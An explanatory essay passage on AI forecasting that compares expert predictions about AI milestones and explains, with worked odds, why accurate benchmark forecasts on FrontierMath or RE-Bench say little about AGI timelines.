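In 2025 the most optimistic quarter of LEAP's experts gave an 81% chance that AI would solve a Millennium Prize Problem, or substantially help to, by 2040. The most pessimistic quarter gave 30%, according to Wladawsky-Berger. If mathematicians accept OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof, AI will have reached this milestone about fourteen years before 2040.

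Forecasts of AI's wider effects have been wrong in both directions. People underestimated revenue and overestimated public concern, and Geoffrey Hinton wrongly expected radiologists to lose their jobs. Epoch AI suggests that good data to extrapolate from is scarcer for such questions. Revenue is only one kind of effect, and a company may pay for AI long before it knows whether it is worth the money.

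### Why accurate benchmark forecasts do not confirm AGI dates

Correctly predicting last year's scores can be weak evidence that a forecaster is right about AGI. Suppose one person expects AGI in 2030 and another in 2050, but both predicted 40% on FrontierMath for the end of 2025. The actual score was 40.7%, which fits both predictions equally well and gives no reason to prefer either date. Even if the first person had given that result a 70% chance and the second 60%, it would shift the odds in the first person's favor by a factor of only 7/6.

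In the 2025 survey, respondents who expected machines to surpass people at every task by 2030 tended to predict higher benchmark scores than the others, but the two groups were about equally accurate. Those who expected later dates did slightly better, though the difference could easily be chance. Similarly, in the 2022 tournament, people's accuracy on the first 38 questions was almost unrelated to how likely they thought a catastrophe was by 2100.

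People can also agree about benchmark scores but disagree about what they mean. Epoch AI gives the example of Eli Lifland, a co-author of *AI 2027*, and Ege Erdil, who co-founded the company Mechanize and thinks AGI is decades away. A crucial difference between them is how much they infer about progress towards AGI from benchmark scores. RE-Bench, for instance, consists of tidy problems with quick feedback, while an AI company's researchers work on millions of lines of code and many projects at once. Even a perfect forecast of RE-Bench scores would not resolve that disagreement.

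To settle the disagreement, forecasters would have to give probabilities for events on which the two sides differ, such as an AI running a long research project without help. Some such questions are already open. In 2022 superforecasters gave a 1% chance, and specialists 9%, that Nick Bostrom would affirm by 2030 that AGI exists. The result will favour the specialists by 9 to 1 if he does, but the superforecasters by only 99 to 91 if he doesn't, which is hardly any evidence.
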